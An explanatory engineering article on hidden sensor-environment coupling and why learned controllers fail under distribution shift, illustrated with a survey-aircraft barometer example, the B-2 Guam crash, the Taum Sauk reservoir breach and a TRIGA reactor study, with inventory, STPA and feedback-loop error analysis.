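# Hidden sensor-environment coupling and the robustness of learned controllers under distribution shift

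## Sensors, learned controllers and hidden coupling

A control system turns sensor readings into actions, as when a thermostat switches a boiler on and off or an autopilot moves an aircraft's control surfaces. One source of error is hidden sensor-environment coupling, in which a reading depends on some feature of the surroundings, such as temperature, moisture, light or air pressure, that the designers did not account for. The feature varied too little in training or testing for anyone to notice its effect. When it later changes, the reading becomes inaccurate but still looks normal. Engineers met this problem long before machine learning, but it is a particular worry for controllers that learn their rules from data, because data gathered under constant conditions don't include what happens when conditions change.

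### States, sensors and feedback loops

The state of a system is the set of quantities that, together with the actions still to come, determines (chance aside) what the system does next. For an aircraft that has to hold its height, the state includes at least the height and the vertical speed. A sensor converts a physical quantity into a number, and the controller has only the number to work with. Control theorists keep the two apart by writing two equations. Nuchkrua and Boonto (2026), in *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees*, write them as

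xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ)

oₜ = h(xₜ, vₜ)

The upper equation describes the dynamics by giving the next state as a function of the present state x, the control input u and a disturbance w, such as a gust. The lower equation gives the observation o as a function of the state and a measurement disturbance v.

A controller joins the two equations into a feedback loop. It turns the observation into an input, which changes the state that produces the next observation. The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the machine-learning textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a coffee boiler whose controller measures a different temperature depending on whether it was previously heating the boiler. A wrong reading is worse in such a loop than on a screen, because the controller acts on it and changes the real system.

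Engineers traditionally derive a controller's rule by hand. The most common design, the PID controller, computes its command from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. A learned controller instead gets its rule from data or from trial and error.

### How engineers train a controller

In reinforcement learning, the controller receives a reward after each action, a number that is higher the better things went. Training adjusts the policy, the rule giving the probability of each action for each observation, to maximise the expected return. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition of the return, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

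For an aircraft that should fly at 60 m, the reward might be the negative squared distance from 60 m. If the engineers compute that distance from the same sensor that feeds the controller, training rewards a steady reading, even if the actual height varies, and doesn't penalize the controller for sensor errors unless they cause a crash.

Imitation learning trains a policy from an expert's behaviour instead of a reward. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, engineers record an expert and fit a policy that reproduces the expert's action for each observation. Such a policy often performs poorly in use because its small mistakes lead it into situations the expert never encountered. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, a 2011 algorithm called DAgger. The half-trained policy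 acts for part of the time, the expert supplies the right action for each resulting observation, and the engineers retrain on the enlarged dataset, which now includes recoveries from bad positions. DAgger widens the range of states in the data, but the data still cover only the weather on the days when the engineers recorded them.

### The measurement map

The measurement map makes the role of the surroundings explicit:

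y = h(x, e) + v

Here y is the reading, x the true state, e the environmental variables and v random noise. An environmental variable is anything other than the quantity being measured that can change the reading. Nuchkrua and Boonto's observation equation has no separate e, so v has to include any effect of the surroundings on the sensor. They allow the distribution of v to be unknown and to vary over time. This formulation is legitimate, but it combines environmental effects and random noise in one symbol, and the two need quite different treatment, as shown below.

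Suppose now that the designer calibrates the sensor, builds the simulator and flies the training flights while e stays at some value e₀. The equation in use is then

y = h(x, e₀) + v

and this is a function of the state alone. Data collected at e₀ can pin that function down as precisely as anyone likes, and they carry no information about h at any other value of e. Two sensors that agree at e₀ and behave wildly differently elsewhere would produce the same training set. Collecting ten times as much of it would not help to tell them apart.

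When e does move, the error in the reading is

b = h(x, e) − h(x, e₀) ≈ (∂h/∂e) · (e − e₀)

The approximation holds for small changes. Its first factor is the sensor's sensitivity to the environment, and its second is how far the environment has moved from e₀. During training the second factor is zero, so b is zero whatever the sensitivity. Even an excellent training result is therefore no evidence that the sensitivity is small. The simplified equation works until e is far enough from e₀ for b to matter to the task.

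Metrologists, who study measurement, call such a variable an influence quantity. JCGM's *influence quantity*, an entry in the vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, defines it as a quantity that does not affect the thing measured but does affect the relation between the instrument's indication and the result. One of its examples is the temperature of a micrometer used to measure a rod. The rod's own temperature is different because it can be part of the definition of the length being measured. Electropedia's *influence quantity* (2001), from an international dictionary of electrical terms, adds that calibration depends on the influence quantities, so a user has to know whether they lie within the specified range before assigning a result. Treating e as fixed is therefore ordinary good practice, provided that somebody checks that it stayed fixed. A hand-derived controller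 usually has a written sensor equation that prompts a reviewer to ask about e, but a policy fitted to recorded readings may contain no such equation.

### A survey aircraft over trees

For example, a small survey aircraft might have to fly 60 m above flat ground, 20 m above the tops of 40 m trees. It works out its height from air pressure, which it measures with a barometer. Pressure falls with height because there is less air overhead. A cubic metre of air near sea level weighs about 12 newtons, so pressure falls by about 12 pascals for each metre of climb. A fall of 1 hectopascal (hPa, or 100 pascals) therefore corresponds to a climb of about 8.3 m.

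The operator zeroes the barometer on the ground before every take-off. Let e be the air pressure at ground level in hPa and e₀ its value at the moment of zeroing. For heights this small the measurement map is very nearly a straight line:

y = x + 8.3 (e₀ − e) + v

When e equals e₀, the reading is the true height plus noise. If the weather then lowers the ground-level pressure by 1 hPa, the sensor on an aircraft at a true height of 60 m reads 68.3 m, and a controller set to hold 60 m will make the aircraft descend.

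The controller in this example is learned, and every training flight lasted under 20 minutes. Even if the pressure had been falling steadily by 1 hPa an hour, it would have changed by only a third of a hectopascal in 20 minutes, causing less than 3 m of error, and on most days the error would be smaller. Zeroing before each take-off also removed the differences between days. The logs could therefore cover a year of mixed weather and still contain almost no variation in e − e₀, the only part of the weather that matters here.

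Pilots already know about this effect. *Barometric Altimeter Errors and Setting Procedures*, guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, quotes the old saying "GOING FROM A HIGH TO A LOW, LOOK OUT BELOW." It also gives a rule of thumb of 1,000 feet of altitude for each inch of mercury, or about 9 m per hPa, which roughly agrees with the 8.3 m above. Below 18,000 feet, in ordinary pressure conditions, pilots keep correcting e₀ by setting the altimeter to a current report from a station along the route and within 100 nautical miles, if there is one.

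The coupling can be dangerous even when it is known. On 23 May 2022 an Airbus A320 nearly hit the ground on approach to Paris. French accident investigators attributed this to an altimeter setting 10 hPa too high, according to AeroInside's *Airhub A320 at Paris on May 23rd 2022, descended below safe height*. At 8.3 m per hPa, the error was about 83 m. The crew had compared altitude with distance to the runway, as procedure requires, but FlightGlobal reported that this check could not have revealed the wrong setting. *Incorrect Barometric Altimeter Setting* (2025), a bulletin from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, says that such checks cannot reveal a wrong setting when the barometric altimeter provides the vertical guidance. The aircraft follows the planned descent by its altimeter, so the altimeter shows the planned altitude at every distance, even if the setting is wrong.

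Pressure is hidden in the survey example only in the sense that this controller and this test programme never varied it.

### What makes a coupling hidden, and what it is not

A coupling is hidden only if a sensor's reading depends on an environmental variable that the design left out, and training and testing did not reveal the dependence. If the design had left out pressure but a six-hour test flight had exposed its effect, the designers would have a known defect to fix. Whether a coupling is hidden depends on the particular project and its records, so a coupling that textbooks describe can be hidden in one aircraft even if it is routinely accounted for in another.

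Averaging reduces random noise but not the error from a pressure change. If v has a standard deviation of 1 m and the errors are independent, the mean of 100 readings has a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The pressure error is the same in all 100 readings, so averaging leaves the whole 8.3 m in place and makes the wrong answer look more precise. This is why it is useful to keep e out of v.

A broken sensor no longer follows its own measurement map. Lemmel and colleagues give the examples of a joint encoder (a sensor for the angle of a robot's joint) that reads a constant offset after a hard impact, and a sensor that stops reporting and leaves its channel at zero. The barometer in the survey aircraft, by contrast, would pass any bench test, and a new one of the same type, zeroed at the same moment, would give the same wrong height. Lemmel and colleagues also stress that after a fault the controller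 still receives inputs of the expected shape, but with values that were not present in training. A coupling can be harder to deal with, because even the values may be familiar. An aircraft that holds its reading at 60 m gives the controller an input of 60, as it did in training.

In an attack, someone chooses the error. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library and set of tests for robust reinforcement learning, simulates an attack by using the current state to compute a bounded perturbation that works against the policy. Errors caused by weather are not deliberately timed to do the most harm, but they can exceed the bounds a designer has assumed and push in one direction for hours. A defence against attacks may therefore not work against weather, and vice versa.

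Chen and colleagues group sensor noise, bias, missing feedback and attacks under the heading "observation shift". This is sensible for a benchmark, since all four enter between the true state and the policy. But a controller could score well under that heading by coping with noise, and its score would then be little evidence of how it handles slow errors caused by the environment.

### New states, a changed measurement map and changed dynamics

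Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs met in use and those met in training. People use the phrase for several quite different events, and Wibowo and colleagues offer a clean way to separate them. They write one step of interaction between a controller and its surroundings as a product of probabilities:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

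Here s is the state, o the observation, a the action, s′ the next state and r the reward. A shift is a change in at least one factor. For example, running the same policy at lower numerical precision changes p(a | s, o), and a new reward changes the last factor. The other factors are the ones that matter for sensors.

*New states* change p(s). The survey aircraft trained between 50 and 70 m but is now launched from a cliff at 150 m. Its barometer is right and the air behaves as before, but the controller has not trained at that altitude. Wibowo and colleagues apply the label only to the state at the start of a run, and attribute unfamiliar states reached later to other causes. An operator will usually want the wider sense, since the controller is outside its training range either way.

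*A changed measurement map* alters p(o | s). For example, if the ground pressure falls by 1 hPa, a reading of 60 m now corresponds to a true height of 51.7 m. The full function h(x, e) stays the same, but the relation between height and reading changes because e has changed. Keeping e separate from the state shows where the harm enters, though it would also be mathematically valid to count air pressure as part of the state and call this a new state.

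*Changed dynamics* alter p(s′ | s, a). For example, if the aircraft carries a heavier camera, the same throttle gives less climb, but the barometer still reads correctly. This can disrupt a controller in ways that are easy to mistake for a sensor problem. A cloned policy may in effect infer a quantity it cannot measure from others it can, using how they varied together in training. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to show that this relation depends on the dynamics.

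After a change of state or dynamics, the barometer still gives the true height, so a better controller could use it. But after a change in the measurement map, the right response to the same reading is different. Dive into Deep Learning makes a similar distinction for prediction problems. In *covariate shift*, new inputs arrive but the correct answer for each input stays the same, while in *concept shift*, the correct answers change. The textbook also points out that if all the correct answers flip while the input distribution stays the same, nobody can detect the change from the inputs alone.

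Wibowo and colleagues construct the equivalent case for a controller. A robot starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the true side. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and somebody has mirrored the camera. The observation "left" has probability 0.7 both times, so anyone who logs only the observations sees no shift, although the camera is now always wrong. The error becomes noticeable only when the robot moves and the picture moves the wrong way. The error from the falling barometer is harder to detect, because the barometer still measures the direction and size of a climb correctly and only its zero point has shifted. Detecting that error requires another source of information about height.

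Success against one of these changes is weak evidence of success against the others. When Chen and colleagues tested methods against one source of shift at a time, a method that trains controllers in simulators with randomised physical parameters did best under changed dynamics, while one that trains them against an adversary tampering with their observations did best under altered observations. They also found that the kind of shift a method is said to handle does not reliably predict where it does well. Wibowo and colleagues found no tests of a change in the observation mechanism in the published studies they selected, but such tests do exist. Chen and colleagues ran some, and Nuchkrua and Boonto simulated abrupt changes in both observations and dynamics. A supplier who says that a controller is "robust to distribution shift" may well have tested it only with accurate sensors.

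## Listing the environmental variables that can change a reading

To test a controller with inaccurate sensors, engineers first have to know what could make the sensors inaccurate. For each sensor, they can list the surrounding conditions that must hold for its reading to be accurate, then estimate the error if one of them doesn't.

### Ranking the possible errors

The procedure has six steps:

1. Write the equation that turns the sensor's raw signal into a reading.
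2. List everything that the equation holds constant or leaves out.
3. Estimate the sensitivity ∂h/∂e for each item, from the equation, a data sheet or a quick measurement.
4. Multiply each sensitivity by the range over which e could plausibly move.
5. Rank the results.
6. Confirm the largest ones, either by varying e on purpose, for example in a test chamber, or by looking for the effect in field logs.

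For example, the survey aircraft's equation, with its 8.3 m per hPa, assumes ordinary air density and constant pressure at ground level. Cold air is denser, so pressure falls more than usual over a 60 m climb and the barometer's altitude reading is too high. The equation also leaves out the sensor's temperature and the speed of the air past the barometer's pressure opening.

The table below is for a three-hour flight during which ground-level pressure falls by 1 hPa an hour. It assumes the sensor drifts by 0.01 hPa per °C and the opening picks up a tenth of the dynamic pressure, which is the extra pressure of the oncoming air.

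| Environmental variable | Sensitivity | Plausible range | Error | Range in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-level pressure since zeroing | 8.3 m per hPa | 3 hPa | 25 m | 0.3 hPa |
| Air temperature | 0.2 m per °C (at 60 m) | 20 °C | 4 m | 20 °C |
| Airspeed | 0.2 m per m/s | 10 m/s | 2 m | 10 m/s |
| Sensor temperature | 0.08 m per °C | 20 °C | 1.7 m | 10 °C |

The sensitivities are in different units, but the errors can be compared because they are all in metres. Ground-level pressure can cause by far the largest error, more than the 20 m between the aircraft and the treetops, and training covered only a tenth of the pressure range. Air temperature could cause an error of 4 m, but the training flights took place over a whole year, so comparing the logs with the true heights could have revealed the effect. The most worrying variables are those that can cause a large error and varied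 little in training.

The plausible range is often the hardest column to fill in. Weather records help with outdoor variables, but the range should cover storage, maintenance and calibration as well as normal operation. The equation h is also hard to write for some sensors. Nobody can write it in full for a camera, but an engineer can still list what the image depends on besides the scene, such as the direction and colour of the light, dirt on the lens and the exposure time.

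*Neutron-induced background in the CONUS experiment* (Hakenmüller, Buck and colleagues, 2019) lists the main uncertainties in the thermal power of the nuclear power station at Brokdorf in Germany, which is calculated from the heat that the reactor passes to a second water circuit. The flow meter contributes an uncertainty of 1.64%, the moisture in the steam 1.56% and the temperature measurements 0.54%. If these errors are independent, the total is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 2.3%. Halving the flow meter's uncertainty would reduce the total to 1.8%, but halving that of the temperature measurements would hardly change it. The square-root rule fails if one environmental variable affects several measurements at once. In the worst case the errors add, to about 3.7%.

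### How the surroundings get into a reading

The surroundings can affect a sensor through at least six physical paths. Going through these paths makes it easier to remember the variables that an equation leaves out.

When a signal crosses a medium such as air or water to reach the sensor, changes in the medium can alter the reading. At the Brokdorf reactor, chambers outside the core count neutrons. According to Hakenmüller and colleagues, their signal depends on the coolant's temperature and boron concentration, and on the relative power of neighbouring fuel assemblies. Boron absorbs neutrons, and its concentration falls over a fuel cycle. The chambers therefore need regular calibration, and between calibrations these dependencies add a systematic uncertainty of up to 1.5%.

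The environment may also act on the sensing element or its mounting. Water can freeze inside an aircraft's angle-of-attack sensor and hold its vane still. If heat bends a camera's bracket by 0.01 radians (about 0.6°), the camera's aim shifts sideways by a metre at a distance of 100 m, even though nothing is wrong with the camera.

Power supplies and electromagnetic fields are a fourth way the environment can change a reading. At 10 cm, the magnetic field from a long straight cable carrying 20 amperes is 40 microtesla, about as strong as the Earth's. A compass at that distance could point almost anywhere, depending on how the cable runs.

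A system's own actuators can disturb its sensors. A drone's propellers change the air pressure around its barometer, so the height reading depends partly on the throttle. An engineer who tests the barometer with the propellers off will miss this effect.

Finally, someone may have calibrated the sensor under unusual conditions. A kitchen scale zeroed with a spoon on it reads too low once the spoon is gone. The error is easy to overlook because it appears when conditions return to normal.

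An attacker can exploit any of these paths. Because the paths overlap, it doesn't much matter which heading a coupling is listed under, as long as it is listed.

### Moisture during calibration: the B-2 crash at Guam

On 23 February 2008 a US Air Force B-2 bomber crashed just after take-off from Guam. *Moisture in sensors caused B-2 accident* (Song, 2008) reports that investigators blamed moisture in the sensors and put the loss at $1.4 billion. According to an Air Force statement in SpaceWar's *B-2 Accident Report Released* (2008), the moisture distorted the data during calibration, which led the flight computers to calculate the wrong airspeed and a negative angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air).

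The B-2 has 24 air-data sensors, which maintenance crews recalibrate whenever their readings differ, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults computer in Guam B-2 crash*. *The Unknown Known* (O'Connor and Lloyd, 2009), a NASA summary of the accident board's findings, reports that three of the sensors were moist on the morning of the crash and an error message called for calibration. The crew adjusted the three sensors using the published procedure, and the message disappeared. About an hour later, the pilots switched on the sensor heaters, as the checklist required. The heaters dried the sensors, but the corrections for moisture stayed in the system.

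Calibration sets e₀, the condition the sensor equation assumes. If a sensor is moist during calibration and dry in flight, its error in flight equals the one calibration removed, but in the opposite direction. On the runway, the aircraft's indicated airspeed was 12 knots too high and its altitude was off by 136 feet. A warning light came on during the take-off run and went out after several seconds, and the crew continued. Immediately after lift-off, the flight computers calculated a negative angle of attack and raised the nose to 30 degrees, and the aircraft was too slow and too low to recover.

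An inventory limited to flight conditions would have missed this, because the sensors were dry in flight. The unusual value of e occurred on the ground an hour earlier. Similarly, in the survey aircraft, the operator's zeroing fixes e₀, so anything that disturbs the barometer at that moment, such as a gust across the opening, offsets the reading for the whole flight.

O'Connor and Lloyd write that maintenance crews on Guam had identified the moisture as a daily nuisance in 2006. The contractor's engineers had recommended heating the sensors before calibration, but only some technicians learned of this and nobody added it to the written procedure. But Major General Floyd Carpenter, who led the investigation, said that until the accident no one had known the sensors to get wet before a flight, Stars and Stripes reported. On either account, the written procedure lacked a fact that mattered.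 Anyone compiling an inventory should therefore ask the people who maintain the sensors what they do that isn't in the manual.

### Sensors that moved: the Taum Sauk reservoir

The Taum Sauk power station in Missouri stores energy by pumping water to a hilltop reservoir. On 14 December 2005 the pumps overfilled it. Water ran over the wall, the dam gave way, and the whole reservoir, about 5.4 million cubic metres, emptied within about 25 minutes. The US energy regulator, FERC, appointed an independent panel to find the technical causes. The panel's report, *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), lists the water-level sensors coming loose as a primary cause.

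These were pressure sensors inside a plastic pipe that ran down the inner slope of the reservoir. Their design elevation was 1,500 feet, so the level in feet was in effect

y = 1500 + p/w

where p is the water pressure at the sensor and w is the weight of a cubic foot of water. The equation holds two things constant. The weight of water changes by about 0.2% between 5 and 20 °C, which makes a difference of about 0.2 feet with 96 feet of water above the sensor. The elevation of the sensor matters more. If the sensor rises by 1 foot it has 1 foot less water above it, and the reading falls by 1 foot.

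The owner, AmerenUE, had installed these sensors in 2004, when it lined the reservoir to stop leaks. The earlier instruments had been bolted to the concrete. Bolts would have pierced the new liner, so the pipes were held by steel cables fastened only at the top and bottom of the slope. The fastenings between pipes and cables failed, and the pipes bowed sideways. The sensors hung from the top of the wall on cables of fixed length, so the bowing pulled them up the slope.

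The panel concluded that the flow of water from the pumps had moved the pipes. Readings had become erratic in August 2005, mainly when both pumps were running. On the evening before the breach, both pumps ran for 12 minutes and the reading didn't change, although the water must have risen by about 2 feet. The panel considered the most logical explanation to be that the sensors were rising as fast as the water. The operators stopped the last pump when the reading was 1,593.7 feet. The panel's best estimate of the true level is at most 1,597.7 feet, about 4 feet higher. The lowest part of the wall was at 1,597.0 feet.

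FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), written by the regulator's own staff, includes a calculation of how far the sensors would rise as a pipe bowed. For a bowed section whose ends are 100 feet apart, the results are:

| Sideways displacement of the pipe | Rise of the sensors |
|---|---|
| 5 ft | 0.44 ft |
| 12 ft | 2.3 ft |
| 15 ft | 3.63 ft |

The error grows roughly with the square of the displacement, so three times the displacement causes about eight times the error. For a perfectly straight pipe, the slope of this curve is zero at the design position, so an engineer who ranked the variables by ∂h/∂e there would have put the mounting at the bottom of the list. Where the response might be curved, it is safer to calculate h(x, e) − h(x, e₀) at the far end of the plausible range.

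AmerenUE noticed the bowing in early October and estimated the displacement at 3 feet. It lowered the pumps' shutoff level by 2 feet, "so that we won't pump over the reservoir walls", as an internal message put it, and planned a repair for the spring. The 2-foot correction was fixed, but the displacement was still changing, and AmerenUE measured it at 14 feet after the breach.

A second coupling may have been present at the same time. When engineers tested the sensors after the breach, one of the two in use read about 7 feet higher in the cold than in the warm at the same pressure. The control system averaged the two, so the indicated level would have been about 3.6 feet too high in December, which on its own would have stopped the pumps early. AmerenUE replied that the shift seemed to appear only under the extreme and abrupt temperature changes of the laboratory test. If the shift occurred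 in the reservoir, it partly cancelled the error from the mounting. Two couplings can mask each other's errors in this way until one changes, so a reading that looks right in the field does not rule out either.

The normal filling level was only 1 foot below the lowest part of the wall. Hendron and colleagues say the potential measurement errors should have been studied more rigorously before such a small margin was chosen.

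### Counts that fell as the water warmed: a TRIGA reactor

The investigators at Taum Sauk could look at the bent pipes, but engineers often have only a correlation between a reading and some environmental variable. A research reactor in Vienna shows how much they can learn from one. The reactor, a TRIGA Mk II, is small, and its core sits in a pool of water. Dorer, Trunner and colleagues (2026), in *Reactor operation induced thermal effects on neutron flux measurements*, counted neutrons at four positions around it while an automatic system held the power constant. At the normal power of 250 kW, the counts fell by up to 3.7% in the first 2 to 2.5 hours after start-up, as the water warmed.

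For most runs they fitted curves of the form f(t) = ae^(−bt) + c to the counts and the temperatures. The table gives the total changes from these curves and the correlation coefficient r, which is −1 when one quantity falls linearly as the other rises and 0 when there is no linear relation. For the 100 kW run they fitted straight lines, so the table gives rates of change instead.

| Position | Power | Temperature rise | Fall in counts | Fall per °C | r |
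|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangential beam tube | 250 kW, cooled | 5.85 °C | 5.0% | 0.86% | −0.95 |
| Radial beam tube | 250 kW, cooled | 6.55 °C | 2.8% | 0.43% | −0.65 |
| Dry irradiation room | 250 kW, cooled | 1.35 °C | 1.4% | 1.0% | −0.87 |
| Thermal column | 250 kW, cooled | 0.69 °C | none found | – | 0.09 |
| Tangential beam tube | 100 kW, uncooled | 0.08 °C per minute | 0.02% per minute | 0.27% | −0.99 |
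| Dry irradiation room | 5 kW, uncooled | under 1 °C | none found | – | −0.26 |

The percentages are approximate. For instance, the curve for the tangential tube implies a fall of 5.0%, which is more than the largest fall that Dorer and colleagues report. The rows are also not strictly comparable, because the temperatures for the tangential tube come from a probe on the graphite reflector around the core, while those for the other positions at 250 kW come from a probe near the pool surface, several metres from the core.

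But the two runs at the tangential tube used the same probe, and their sensitivities differ by a factor of three. If the temperature at that probe determined the counts, they should have fallen by about the same amount per degree in both runs. The probe's temperature is more likely a proxy for something else, perhaps the temperature of another part of the reactor, which warms at a different rate when the power is lower and the cooling is off. An engineer who corrected the counts at 100 kW with the sensitivity measured at 250 kW would overcorrect by a factor of three, despite the correlation of −0.99 between temperature and counts.

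The thermal column, a large block of graphite, is the position where no correlation appeared. Dorer and colleagues suggest that neutrons passing through the graphite come close to the temperature of their surroundings before they reach the detector. They also take the missing correlation as evidence that the reactor's own instruments did not cause the effect. However, the temperature rose by only 0.69 °C during that run. At the sensitivities found at other positions at 250 kW, that rise would have lowered the counts by 0.3 to 0.7%, while each one-minute count had a random uncertainty of about 0.12%. A drop of that size should have been detectable, so the result is some evidence against an equally strong coupling at the thermal column, but it does little to rule out a weaker one.

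The same problem arises with any field log. If σ is the random error of each reading, n the number of independent readings and s the standard deviation of e in the log, the standard error of the estimated sensitivity is about

σ / (s√n)

Halving the variation in an environmental variable e means that four times as many readings are needed to estimate its effect with the same precision. If a survey aircraft's operator had 100 height readings with a random error of 1 m, an independent measurement of height for each, and a ground-level pressure that varied by 0.1 hPa, the standard error of the estimated sensitivity would be 1 m per hPa. That is small enough to detect a sensitivity of 8.3 m per hPa. If the pressure varied by only 0.01 hPa, the standard error would be 10 m per hPa, too large to detect the effect. A finding of "no correlation" therefore means little unless the engineer also reports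 how much e varied.

After start-up, the temperature and the counts both change quickly and then level off. Any two quantities that do this will be strongly correlated, whether or not one affects the other. Dorer and colleagues leave open whether the counts fall because fewer neutrons reach the detectors or because the neutrons become slightly faster and so harder to detect. Someone who estimates reactor power from the counts will get a wrong answer in both cases, but only the second is an error in measuring the neutrons themselves. To separate the effects, Dorer and colleagues suggest running the reactor at a few kilowatts and heating the water independently, which would vary e on purpose.

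A deliberate test has to vary e realistically. The cold-water result from Taum Sauk suggests including both fast and slow temperature changes, since a sensor may respond differently to them. Returning to the starting conditions at the end also helps to show whether the reading returns too, since a damp sensor, for example, may take hours to dry.

### What System-Theoretic Process Analysis adds

Taum Sauk had two backup probes near the top of the wall that were supposed to stop the pumps when water touched them. After the breach, the panel had these probes tested in clear and muddy water, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and with ice on them, and they worked every time. But the upper probe was 0.7 feet higher than the lowest part of the wall, and the lower one was about 5 inches too high. After false alarms, AmerenUE had also changed the software so that both probes had to stay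 wet for 60 seconds before the pumps would stop. Originally, either probe could stop them.

The probes themselves worked, so a component-by-component list would not have revealed this problem, which came from their height relative to the wall and the rule that combined their signals. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method developed by Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at MIT, is designed to find problems of this kind. Analysts start with the accidents they want to prevent and the hazardous states that lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of control loops, including the people who operate and maintain it. For each control action, they ask when it would be hazardous to omit it, to take it, to take it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they look for ways each of these could happen, such as a controller acting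 correctly on a false picture of the system.

For Taum Sauk, the hazardous state is water above the lowest part of the wall, and the main control action is stopping the pumps. To work out how the pumps could fail to stop in time, analysts have to compare the heights of the probes and the wall. They also have to ask how the level reading could be too low while the pumps are running, and the loop diagram shows that the pumps push water past the sensors.

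The method would treat the maintenance crew's recalibration at Guam as a control action too. The analysts would ask when recalibrating is hazardous, for example when the sensors are in a condition they won't be in during flight. O'Connor and Lloyd report that people had regarded the calibration as "benign" because they thought it affected only the altimeter.

The right question is easy to find after an accident, so these examples don't prove that an STPA team would have asked it beforehand. STPA also doesn't measure how large an error is. A pump that moves a sensor by a millimetre and one that moves it by 4 feet look the same in the diagram, so engineers still need the sensitivity ranking to decide which variables to use as test factors.

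Neither method produces a complete list, because both depend on what the analysts know. The B-2 board had to consult design engineers who had left the programme more than ten years earlier to find anyone who understood the systems well enough. Researchers have modelled TRIGA reactors for decades, but the Vienna measurements still have no agreed explanation. Two variables can also have a combined effect that neither has alone, and a list of 20 variables contains 190 pairs.

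A list can also go out of date. At Taum Sauk, a careful inventory from 2003 would have described instruments bolted to the concrete, but a project to stop leaks would have made it wrong a year later. Engineers should therefore repeat the inventory after any change near a sensor, even if nobody has touched the sensor. A reviewer can learn a lot from the date on the list and from whether maintenance staff helped write it.

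## Calculating what a feedback loop does with a wrong reading

A sensitivity ranking gives the size of the error in each reading. Once a controller acts on that reading, a short formula from control theory gives how far the true height moves and how much of the error remains visible.

### How the loop divides the error

In a linear loop, doubling every input doubles every output. Let P be the plant, meaning the thing under control, and K the controller. Each acts as a gain, the size of its output per unit of input, and the gain depends on how quickly the input varies. If r is the set value, u the command, x the true output, y the reading and n the sensor error, then

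y = x + n

u = K(r − y)

x = Pu

The error n includes both the environmental error and the random noise from the measurement map. Combining the three equations gives x = PK(r − x − n), and solving for x gives

x = Tr − Tn, where T = PK/(1 + PK)

Adding n to both sides gives the reading:

y = Tr + Sn, where S = 1/(1 + PK)

*Controller Design*, a textbook chapter on PID control, has the same expressions. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, omits the minus sign on Tn. The omission is harmless for random noise, which can be positive or negative, but for a drift the sign determines whether the aircraft climbs or descends.

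T and S always add up to 1, so the loop can't remove a sensor error. It only divides the error between the true output and the reading. For a constant error of +8.3 m, the division depends on the loop gain PK as follows:

| Loop gain PK | Change in true height | Change in reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.2 m | +4.2 m |
| 10 | −7.5 m | +0.75 m |
| 100 | −8.2 m | +0.08 m |
| Infinite | −8.3 m | 0 |

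Engineers want a high loop gain because it suppresses outside disturbances. S is also the share of a disturbance that remains in the output, so a loop gain of 100 reduces the effect of a steady load to about 1%. Dahleh and colleagues therefore recommend a high loop gain at low frequencies, where most disturbances are, and a low one at high frequencies, where they expect most measurement noise. They add that designers rarely need S and T to be small in the same frequency range. Slow sensor drift is an exception because it occurs at the same low frequencies as the disturbances. Raising the loop gain there moves more of the drift error out of the reading, where someone might have seen it, and into the true state.

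The case in the last row of the table is common in practice. A controller with integral action adds up past errors and keeps changing its command until the reading equals the set value. Its gain for a constant input is infinite, and Boyd shows in *Integral action* that S is then exactly 0 for that input, provided the loop is stable. He also points out that some plants integrate by themselves. Height, for example, is the accumulated climb rate, so a height loop can hide a constant error completely even if its controller has no integral term.

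### Where the error still shows

The same equations give the command. With r left out, it is

u = −(T/P)n

When T is close to 1, this is the command needed to move the true output by −n. Whether anyone can notice it depends on the plant. If a thermostat's sensor hangs in a draught and reads 2 °C too low, the room stays at 22 °C instead of 20 °C. When it is 0 °C outside, the heating uses about 10% more power for as long as the error lasts. An aircraft needs almost the same throttle for level flight at 52 m as at 60 m, so its control effort changes only while it is descending.

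A sensor outside the loop can also reveal the error. At 51.7 m instead of 60 m, objects on the ground look 16% larger to a camera pointing straight down, and a laser rangefinder gives a shorter distance. The difference between the barometer's reading and its set value doesn't reveal the error because the controller acts to keep that difference small, so an operator who plots only that will think the loop is working well.

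### Time to hazard for the survey aircraft

To put numbers on this, assume that the survey aircraft promptly follows a commanded climb rate and that its controller commands

u = k(60 − y), with k = 0.1 per second

A reading 1 m too high then makes the aircraft descend at 0.1 m/s. Let the sensor error grow at a constant rate a. The reading changes with the aircraft's own movement and with the error, so its rate of change is k(60 − y) + a. It settles where this is zero, at

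y = 60 + a/k

When the ground-level pressure falls by 1 hPa an hour, a is 8.3 m an hour, or 2.3 mm a second, and a/k is 2.3 cm. Nobody would notice an extra 2.3 cm in a reading whose random noise has a standard deviation of 1 m, but the true height falls by 8.3 m an hour. The aircraft starts 20 m above the treetops, so it reaches them after 20/8.3 = 2.4 hours.

In general, for a steady drift that passes almost whole into the true state,

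time to hazard = safety margin / drift rate

At 3 hPa an hour, the aircraft would reach the treetops in 48 minutes. At 1 hPa an hour in calm air, it would reach them about 35 minutes before the end of the three-hour flight used for the ranking. If gusts already move it up and down by 5 m, the usable margin is 15 m, which would last 1.8 hours at 1 hPa an hour.

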